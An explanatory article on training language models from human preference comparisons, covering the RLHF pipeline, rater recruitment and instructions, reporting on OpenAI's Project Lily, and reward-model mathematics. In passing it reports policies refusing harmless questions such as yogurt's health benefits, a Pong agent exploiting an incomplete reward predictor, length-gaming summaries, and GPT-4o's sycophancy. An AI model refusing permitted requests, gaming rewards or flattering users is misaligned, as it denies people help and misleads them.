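# Human preference panels in the training of language models: how raters shape a model's taste and where the method is limited

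## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show people, called raters, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well under the second model. The raters whose judgments are used to train a language model make up its preference panel. OpenAI popularized the method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and developers of chat assistants have relied on some version of it since.

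### From predicting text to answering

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict the next token in web pages, books and code, a phase they call pretraining. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) puts the usual amount of pretraining text at five to fifty trillion tokens or more.

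Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert, a researcher who has built several open models, gives the example "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a tuned model of the same size, answers in a full sentence with Bush's name and dates in office, then stops. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, points out that a base model may follow a question about the capital of Italy with only more quiz questions, because quiz questions in the training text usually come one after another.

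Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into a useful assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests, or prompts, and the model trains on these examples by the same word-by-word prediction as in pretraining. For InstructGPT, the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. This was a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data, but it was enough to teach the model to answer requests.

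*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three weaknesses of imitation. The training formula does not distinguish serious departures from the example, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Finally, a model trained only on human sentences can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

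Comparisons avoid part of the difficulty because most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why the method works. Developers also cannot simply write down a formula for a good answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula for success will often produce behaviour that meets the formula but isn't what the person wanted. They also found that people compare two things more consistently than they score one thing alone.

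A comparison shows only that one answer is better than the other, as Lambert notes, and both may be right or both wrong.

### One prompt through the three stages

One prompt that Lambert uses asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Developers give the prompt to a model that has already learned to answer questions through supervised fine-tuning, and have it write two answers. One explains that the Apollo program culminated in a lunar landing in 1969 and that astronauts collected samples. The other tells of people who built a special rocket, and of two astronauts who walked on the moon and came home safely.

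In the first stage, a rater reads both answers and picks one, probably the rocket story. The training data includes the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not normally the rater's reason, which might have been the short words, the plot or the safe return.

Developers then build a reward model, usually by copying the language model and replacing its last layer so that it outputs a single number, or score, instead of a next word. They train it to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one, using a formula that converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. After training on thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, including answers to new prompts.

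In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers to the moon-landing prompt and many others. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. No rater reads these answers, which saves a lot of human labour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which the policy trained on two million of its own answers, while people had made only 5,000 choices.

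Developers normally add a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as its answers drift from those of the model it started from. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style.

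Accounts of the pipeline number the stages differently. OpenAI's description of InstructGPT counts supervised fine-tuning as step one and groups the comparisons and the reward model as step two. Developers also vary the procedure. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, using the best models from each round in the next and the reward model only to filter answers. Direct preference optimisation, another variant, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

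### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to language models. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to teach behaviour that a person could recognise but not demonstrate. They asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than one per cent of what the system did.

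They also met an early case of a problem discussed in later sections. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated them, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same volley going indefinitely. The program had been trained to satisfy a predictor of human choices that captured only part of what people wanted.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They needed only 5,000 comparisons to tune the model's style so that it continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive manner. People preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time.

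The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. But the raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and none to penalise copying, and some may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that when the same raters train and test a model, a good result shows that the model matches the raters' preferences but leaves open whether they judged the right thing.

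Stiennon and colleagues worked closely with their raters, giving them detailed instructions, sharing a chat room with them and regularly checking their choices against the researchers' own. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had trained only on examples, the figure was 43%.

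Some of that gain came from length. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered their score against the human-written ones by about five percentage points. The content also changed, as in the summaries of a Reddit post by a young man who wants advice on his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The summary from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only on examples mentions the beach and asks what to bring. The summary from a model of the same size trained on comparisons includes the bicycles, his nerves and his excitement, and ends by thanking the reader.

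InstructGPT extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and drew most of the prompts from people trying out OpenAI's models. They used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final stage. The method became well known because raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. On tasks where the model should use only the text in front of it, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

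The small InstructGPT model had learned to do what people asked, which the larger GPT-3 often failed to do even though it held at least as much knowledge. To check whether their prompts had favoured InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got much the same result. Raters who had supplied no training data also agreed with the original panel, although they came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

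### Taste, correctness and safety

Among other things, a panel's choices teach a model taste, meaning its stable preferences in style, tone, form and content among acceptable answers. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, illustrates this with two answers to a question about the capital of France. One is the single word "Paris". The other names Paris and adds a little history and a mention of the Eiffel Tower. Both are correct and harmless, so a rater's choice between them is a choice between brevity and fullness. A model trained on enough choices favoring the longer answer will tend to elaborate on other questions too.

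If a user asks for the capital of France, the answer "Lyon" fails on correctness, however well written it is. Accurate, well-written instructions for poisoning someone fail on safety. Taste concerns the choice among answers that are both correct and safe, and for a poem it covers nearly everything that matters. Some developers make a similar division in training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, treats being free of errors as a precondition and sets separate goals for natural, empathetic conversation and for quality in particular tasks such as writing and role-play.

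The division is much less clear in the data. A rater gives one verdict, and as Lambert observes, the reward model then reduces helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length to one number. A rater who chose the longer Paris answer could have preferred it for its facts or for its length. The moon-landing pair is even harder to classify, because a six-year-old needs the plain wording for the answer to be useful at all.

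*How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that RLHF changes a model's style, but argues that style is bound up with what a text conveys and that people pay for it, as the sales of well-told retellings show. It disagrees with researchers who have sometimes dismissed this side of training as "just style transfer" on the view that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and later stages only adjust the presentation. The essay's argument rests more on experience than on experiment, but it fits how people use assistants, since much of what they ask for has many correct answers and they still have to read the one they get.

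### Where human preferences stand in 2026

Developers now train language models using two other sources of judgment alongside human comparisons. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running tests on a piece of code or comparing a sum with the known result. AI feedback comes from a language model that judges answers in place of a person, sometimes against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

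Post-training now centres on verifiable rewards. Lambert and Timbers date this change to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model around large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. By 2026 many developers were training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then merging their skills into one model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. Exact checks are attractive because they don't require a model of anyone's preferences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for omitting RLHF. A program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set, so there was no need for a reward model whose errors might obscure the signal.

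No program can check which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, so developers still use preferences for these questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one model trained with RLHF and one trained without it. The larger model, Super, was trained with verifiable rewards and RLHF, and also learned from a specialist model for alignment, meaning behaviour in line with what people want. The smaller model, Lightning, was trained only with example answers and verifiable rewards. Lambert writes that even models advertised for their reasoning, which are trained heavily on checkable problems, "still utilize large amounts of RLHF".

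Human feedback may now reach a model only indirectly, however. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a language model to act as judge, using a published set of human comparisons and votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that data and had a similar judge compare every pair of answers that the model being trained wrote to a prompt. Such judges provide AI feedback based on standards learned from people. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, involves no new human judgment. It uses a ready-made reward model and takes its prompts from an older collection of human comparisons, but ignores the choices people made there.

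Relying on machine judgment harms a model's taste, and at least one developer has tried to correct this. According to *GLM-5*, training only on model-written answers tends to produce prose that is verbose, formulaic and recognisably a model's. The model's developers therefore added answers written by human experts to anchor the style. People thus contribute as writers again, as they did in supervised fine-tuning.

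Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of a current assistant's taste comes directly from raters. Even a small contract for human comparisons costs around $500,000, and many new teams do without them. Lambert reports that nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human and AI preference data, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He thinks human preferences "haven't gone away" but develop slowly, while most of the industry's attention is elsewhere. Companies do still buy human comparisons, and Arena, which sells them as a way of testing models, reached annualised revenue of roughly $100 million within about eight months of launching that service.

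## Who the raters are and what they are asked to do

Developers usually get their comparisons from data vendors, companies that recruit raters, manage their work and deliver their judgments in bulk. For InstructGPT, OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the vendor Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Some OpenAI projects now involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that the technology news site 404 Media described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

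### Buying comparisons

Lambert describes what it is like to buy preference data. Vendors have more demand than they can meet, so getting a contract depends partly on reputation and connections. They favour customers with large budgets and well-known names, and often discount the first batches to get a team "hooked". Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data openly, which may be one reason so little human preference data is public.

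The developer and the vendor then agree on written instructions and a schedule. Raters who can judge mathematics or code are scarce, so the developer has to book them weeks ahead. If the developer later wants to wait for its next model, it may not be able to move the dates, because the vendor has already scheduled its workers.

A small, half-million-dollar contract might run for six weeks, with a batch of data every week. The developer and vendor spend the first weeks working out what they want from the raters, and the developer expects to throw away more of these batches than of later ones. It hopes to see its model improving by the fourth or fifth week. It needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, because it has to train on the data to find out what the vendor should change. A first-time team may see no improvement, but the contract continues anyway, and raters spend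 the last weeks comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

### Hiring and pay

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters with a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful answers. It hired people who did well on both. A separate group of raters, who supplied no training data, did not take the test. They agreed with one another at least as often as the screened raters did, so the test was probably not what made the panel's judgments consistent. It could still have affected what the panel liked, because OpenAI decided which answers to the test were good.

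Pay varies widely. Contractors for Bard, the assistant Google later renamed Gemini, earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing answers at high speed, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The article summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with workers at two Google suppliers, Appen and Accenture.

The news agency AFP reports that most data labellers, a group that includes raters, work freelance or on short contracts without employee protections. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the agency that they form a "digital underclass". In September 2025 almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps to train Gemini, after several of them complained about differences in pay. Who these professional raters are and how their workplace affects the data they produce are open questions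 in the field, according to Lambert.

### The written instructions

Raters follow written instructions that explain what the developer means by a better answer. Lambert describes current instructions as intricate, with long lists of priorities and unusual cases. The best-known public example is from InstructGPT. OpenAI supplemented those instructions with training sessions and a chat room where raters could ask questions.

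The raters had to work out from each prompt what its author wanted, and to skip it if they couldn't tell. They also had to consider what the author wanted but hadn't said, such as true statements and text free of abuse. Of the prompts, 46% were requests to write something, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas. OpenAI's illustrative examples include a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, and a formal text to rewrite in a lighter tone. Another prompt introduces Marv, a chatbot who answers questions reluctantly and with sarcasm. A polite answer from Marv would be a bad one, so the rater has to judge his answers by the prompt's description of him.

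Raters scored each answer's overall quality from one to seven and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. These covered whether the answer followed the instruction, made things up, or contained sexual or violent material, harmful advice, an opinion or a moral judgment. None concerned length, clarity or wit, so the raters' taste in prose entered the data through the overall score and their ranking of the answers, where they could apply their own standards.

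At first, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". It found that this required too much speculation about how somebody might use the answer, so during the project it switched to narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrated a protected group.

Raters also needed instructions for handling harmful requests, where the most helpful answer might be the worst one. While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it cared about these most. OpenAI explained that training a model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions, which it left for later.

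The raters had not written most of the prompts, so even a careful rater could misread what a user had intended, as OpenAI acknowledged.

### On the rater's screen

Lambert reproduces an early rating screen from Anthropic with the usual parts. The rater chats with the model and, at the bottom of the page, sees two possible replies and a scale for choosing between them. The rater can also write notes and rate the conversation as a whole.

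Rating scales differ in whether they allow a tie. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Arena also lets visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's scale had eight points and therefore no middle, so a rater who saw no difference still had to pick a side, and might do so for a reason as slight as a friendlier opening line.

To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had its InstructGPT raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of *n* answers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. The rater reads the prompt only once for all of these comparisons.

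Conversations of several turns complicate the work. The rater usually judges only the last reply. Some projects ask for a choice at every turn and continue the conversation from the chosen reply, so the rater never finds out where the other would have led. Developers can then use each turn as a separate training example, but they have to do this carefully, since a few long conversations might otherwise count for too much.

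It is also unclear whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies, a question Lambert credits to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The concern is flattery. Someone who has just told the model about a business plan may prefer the reply that praises it, while a stranger might prefer the one that points out the missing costs. But someone has to type the next message in a conversation straight away, so having different people write and judge makes long conversations impractical to collect.

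Researchers have done little to measure how such screen details affect choices, and Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science. Response speed can also matter, because people are now used to models that reason before they answer. Some may think a model less intelligent if it replies too quickly, even though they would also like their answer sooner.

### Ratings, rankings and the final label

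Developers can ask raters to score each answer separately, for example from one to five, which is called rating, or to compare two answers, which is called ranking. Both judgments may be recorded as a single digit, but the digits mean different things. A 2 on the five-point comparison scale means the rater found answer A somewhat better than answer B, but A may still be a poor answer.

Most developers train on rankings and keep ratings as additional information. Rankings remove the effect of a rater's general strictness. A generous rater might give two poems a five and a four, and a severe one might give them a three and a two, but both prefer the first poem. Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. For example, developers have paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of judgments, with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

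Much of the detail is discarded before training. Anthropic's raters used an eight-point scale, but its researchers kept only which of the two answers was better, and Lambert notes that others have done the same. If one rater finds the rocket story about the moon landing far better than the drier account, and another finds it only slightly better, the reward model receives two identical labels. The strength of people's preferences can then show up only in how many of them choose the same answer.

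In some experiments, researchers have also asked people to mark individual words or passages as good or bad, write comments, or correct answers. Such feedback contains more information per answer but is more complicated to collect.

### Why the answers should come from the current model

Developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers written by the model they are training or a closely related one. They call this on-policy data. In reinforcement learning generally, the term means data from the latest version of the policy, but people who work with preference data use it more loosely for anything from the current family of models.

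Models have different writing habits, and a comparison shows raters' preferences only about the habits that appear in its two answers. If a model has started to open every reply with a compliment, comparisons of older answers without compliments won't show whether raters like the new openings. Lambert points to research showing that on-policy comparisons, which use answers from the model being trained, matter for RLHF, and that popular datasets that mix answers from many models are a weaker substitute. He adds that this need is not well documented, although the published accounts of early Claude models and of Meta's Llama 2 are consistent with it. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

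This is why developers buy comparisons in weekly batches and cannot easily stockpile them. For InstructGPT, most of the answers being compared came from models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and some came from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. Example answers written by people stay useful longer and are less urgent to buy, because developers train a base model on them directly, without comparing them with the model's own output.

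### Ordinary users as raters

Anyone who uses a chat assistant may also supply judgments. Many products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT sometimes presents two answers and asks which is better. Midjourney, an image generator, produces several pictures for each request and learns from the one the user selects. Some companies train on these judgments, and others use them only to decide which version of a model performs better.

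A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, without a rejected alternative to compare it with. Developers can use these ratings with methods such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a label of good or bad. A choice between two answers fits the usual procedure but may contain little information. Lambert shows a pair that ChatGPT once offered him in which the two answers had nearly the same content.

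Users know why they asked a question and can tell whether the answer helped, while hired raters have to guess. But raters have a written standard, time set aside for reading and a supervisor who may check their work. Users have none of these and can ignore the feedback buttons. Those who press them are likely to do so because an answer pleased or annoyed them. Their feedback is a good measure of satisfaction, but training on it risks encouraging flattery, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too eager to please. Arena's visitors are also unpaid, but they come to compare models and often have no use for the answer.

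Paid raters want to keep earning and be hired for the next project, so they have reason to follow the instructions but also to finish quickly.

### Project Lily

The distinction between users and hired raters has been less clear at OpenAI since at least September 2026. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the company was using hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT conversations, some of them in full, and to rate and criticise the replies. The report relies on leaked internal documents, real prompts that 404 Media saw, and an unnamed person who works with the prompts.

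According to the documents, the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides. Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, adds that raters check whether the reply answers the prompt and look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim to know what an experience is like or mention its habits as a chef.

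These rules cover style in much more detail than the eleven questions for InstructGPT did. A rater who enjoys emojis is not supposed to reward them, so a model trained on these judgments learns OpenAI's taste along with the panel's. According to Tech Times, the raters do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and they work separately from the teams that handle threats of harm. If that is right, Project Lily's raters judge taste almost exclusively.

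OpenAI's contractors are paid better than the Bard raters were. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) names Crossing Hurdles as one of the recruiting firms and puts the pay on some assignments above $50 an hour. One anonymous reviewer nevertheless called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. This is only one person's account, but where rules do change during a project, a reply that a rater marked down one week might have passed in another, and a model trained on both weeks' data has to fit both judgments.

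Raters can see a summary above each prompt of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. This gives raters some of the context that InstructGPT's raters lacked, but it clearly reduces the user's privacy. The raters do not see usernames, and OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first, though the company acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) points out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

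The unnamed worker doubted that users know people may read their chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this, and OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI may train on conversations from its consumer plans unless the user opts out. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, but said it does so only for users who have opted in and only after removing account identifiers. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats. Constantin argues that European law requires OpenAI to inform users when it collects a conversation, whether or not a contractor could identify them, and cites a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

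### Raters who use AI, and raters who choose badly on purpose

A week after the first report, Cox described contractors who had lost work on OpenAI projects because they used AI to do it. He had obtained more internal documents and spoken to three contractors, all anonymous because they were not allowed to talk to the press. Two said that people had been dismissed or removed from projects for this reason. One said that it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published a count.

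One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

The vendors employ reviewers to check the raters' work. The reviewers' instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools, and also forbid AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers have to judge whether a rater used AI from the overall pattern, such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes or very fast work, and must not tell a suspected rater which signs they noticed. These signs are more useful for written criticism than for a choice between two answers, which contains no prose to examine. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a plausible time and then clicks on it would be hard to catch.

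Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the three contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the excerpt of the report in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

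Cox connects the practice with model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when developers train models on model-written text. International Business Times rightly notes that his reporting does not prove such a decline at OpenAI. The more immediate problem for a panel is that the developer pays for a person's preference but may get a chatbot's, and the data don't show which judgments came from chatbots.

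A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, said they chose answers at random without paying attention to them, or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," they said. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. This is again a single anonymous account, and it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

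Arithmetic supports the contractor's doubt, at least for a large panel. Suppose 100 raters would all prefer answer A to answer B. If ten of them choose at random instead, about five will still pick A, and it wins by about 95 to 5. If the ten deliberately pick B, A wins by 90 to 10. Sabotage therefore takes twice as many votes from A as random choice does, but A still wins. One saboteur matters more where only a few raters cover a subject, as may happen with a less common language or a specialised field.

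## How comparisons become a score

Developers turn raters' choices into scores by training the reward model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Bradley and Terry assumed that each thing under comparison has a hidden strength. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so if A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A wins three times out of four. Strengths must be positive, whereas a neural network can output any number. As Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, using the logarithm of the strength as the score solves this problem. The formula then becomes:

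P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A reward model gives two answers to the same prompt, A and B, the scores r_A and r_B. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is P = σ(r_A − r_B). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Chess ratings work in much the same way, giving each player a number based on wins and losses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess ratings change after new games, which can correct earlier errors, while a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons may lack this correction. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and has remained in use.

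### Training on choices

For every comparison, developers compute a loss, a number that grows as the reward model's prediction gets worse:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen is the score of the answer the rater picked, r_rejected is the score of the other answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The σ term is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and rises steeply as it approaches 0. Training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

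Suppose 100 raters compare the two moon-landing answers and 73 choose the rocket story. The average loss is lowest when the rocket story's score is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, because the formula then gives it a 73% chance of winning. At that difference, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, for each label that favours the rocket story and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, for each that favours the drier account, which averages 0.58 over the 100 labels. The average would be 0.69 if the two answers had equal scores and 0.67 if the difference were 2, so a difference that understates or overstates the raters' preference increases the loss.

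A label changes the scores more when it contradicts the prediction. When the scores differ by 1.0, each of the 73 majority labels pushes them apart with a force of 0.27, and each of the 27 minority labels pushes them together with a force of 0.73. Both totals are about 20, so the scores don't change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the general result that training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

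Real collections rarely contain 100 verdicts on one pair, and many pairs have only one. A single verdict is always unanimous, and unanimous verdicts have no best difference in score, because widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more. But the same network has to fit thousands of other comparisons, which limits how far it can separate any one pair. Developers also usually stop after one pass through the data to keep the model from memorising individual pairs. This may be too cautious, since Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of their own 18 leading reward models had gone through the data twice.

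### What the numbers mean

A score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt. If developers added 100 to every score, the differences between scores would stay the same, and so would every prediction. A score of 5 therefore does not show that an answer is good. The added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 4 and a lasagne recipe scores 2, the comparisons give no reason to think the poem is better.

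The formula also assumes that differences in score add up. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, A's score should be about 2 points above C's, which means 88% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no three scores can fit all three results. When developers collect equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.46 above B and B the same amount above C, which predicts 61% for A over B and 72% for A over C. When they rarely compare A with C, both differences are about 1.

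*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's preferences do not fit the formula, the best-fitting scores depend on how developers sampled the answers for comparison. Two developers could therefore hire the same raters and get different scores for the same answers.

Economists justify representing preferences by a single number with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem shows that this is possible if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Raters' preferences change while they work, depend on the framing of the question, and involve several qualities at once.

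### What one number leaves out

The loss leaves out who the rater was, as well as the rater's reasons. If a teacher picks the rocket story and an engineer picks the drier account, the two labels count against each other. Factors that have little to do with the answers, such as the design of the rating screen, also affect the score.

The loss also doesn't measure whether both answers were bad. Suppose both name Lyon as the capital of France, one curtly and one in a friendly sentence. If the rater prefers the friendly one, the reward model learns to favour friendliness, but the label doesn't lower both scores. InstructGPT's raters also graded answers from one to seven, which could have revealed the problem, but the loss uses only the order.

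A 60% majority for A corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4, whatever the reason for the majority. Every rater might lean slightly towards A and pick it six times out of ten. Or 60% might always want A and 40% always want B, in which case a model that learns to write A disappoints the same people every time (see the later section on pooling). Or 20% might strongly prefer A while everyone else picks at random. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that common practice keeps only the score and drops the variation in people's judgments.

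For Llama 2, Meta tried to preserve the strength of each preference, which a simple comparison loses, by subtracting a margin m inside the loss. The loss became −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, a rater gives the chosen answer a 5 and the rejected one a 2, so m is 3, and the scores have to be three points further apart than without the margin for the same loss. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its improvements diminished at scale.

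### From rated answers to unrated ones

A reward model can score new answers because it starts as a language model. As it processes a prompt and an answer, it computes a long list of numbers that represents the text. The new last layer multiplies each number in the final token's list by a weight and adds the results to get the score. Texts with similar lists get similar scores. If the network represents both the rocket story and an explanation of volcanoes as simple accounts for a child, raters' choices about the first will also affect the score of the second.

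Much of what a reward model can recognise comes from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues used the same comparisons to train reward models built on different language models. In mathematics, those built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known to be good at the subject, beat those built on Llama models ten times larger. The comparisons mattered more in other areas. One set of comparisons was particularly helpful for safety and for recognising answers that stay on topic, another was better for factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average.

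A reward model can also learn features that accompany good answers but don't make them good. Suppose raters prefer answers with more correct facts, and these answers are longer in 70% of the comparisons. The reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, since length is much easier to detect than a correct fact. Training will not correct this unless the data include enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

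*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained mainly for harmlessness that refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second one, not used in training, penalised them. A likely explanation is that raters often prefer refusals when they compare answers to harmful requests, so the first model learned to reward refusal whatever the request. The problem did not arise with another set of prompts, which were all harmful, because refusing was the right response to them.

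### Reward models that write an assessment first

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. It might list criteria for the prompt, compare the two answers on each one and then name a winner. Developers can read the assessment, and the model can use different criteria for a condolence letter and a piece of code. But writing the assessment takes time and computing power, and developers still use models that output only a number. *Rufus-Air* used one in 2026 and added a penalty proportional to the answer's length.

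Neither generative nor number-only reward models are better on every test. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared their own eight-billion-parameter generative model with a range of others. On RewardBench, an older general test, a number-only model with 27 billion parameters scored 93.8% and theirs scored 87.2%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content without being affected by style, the number-only model scored 67.3% and theirs scored 75.7%.

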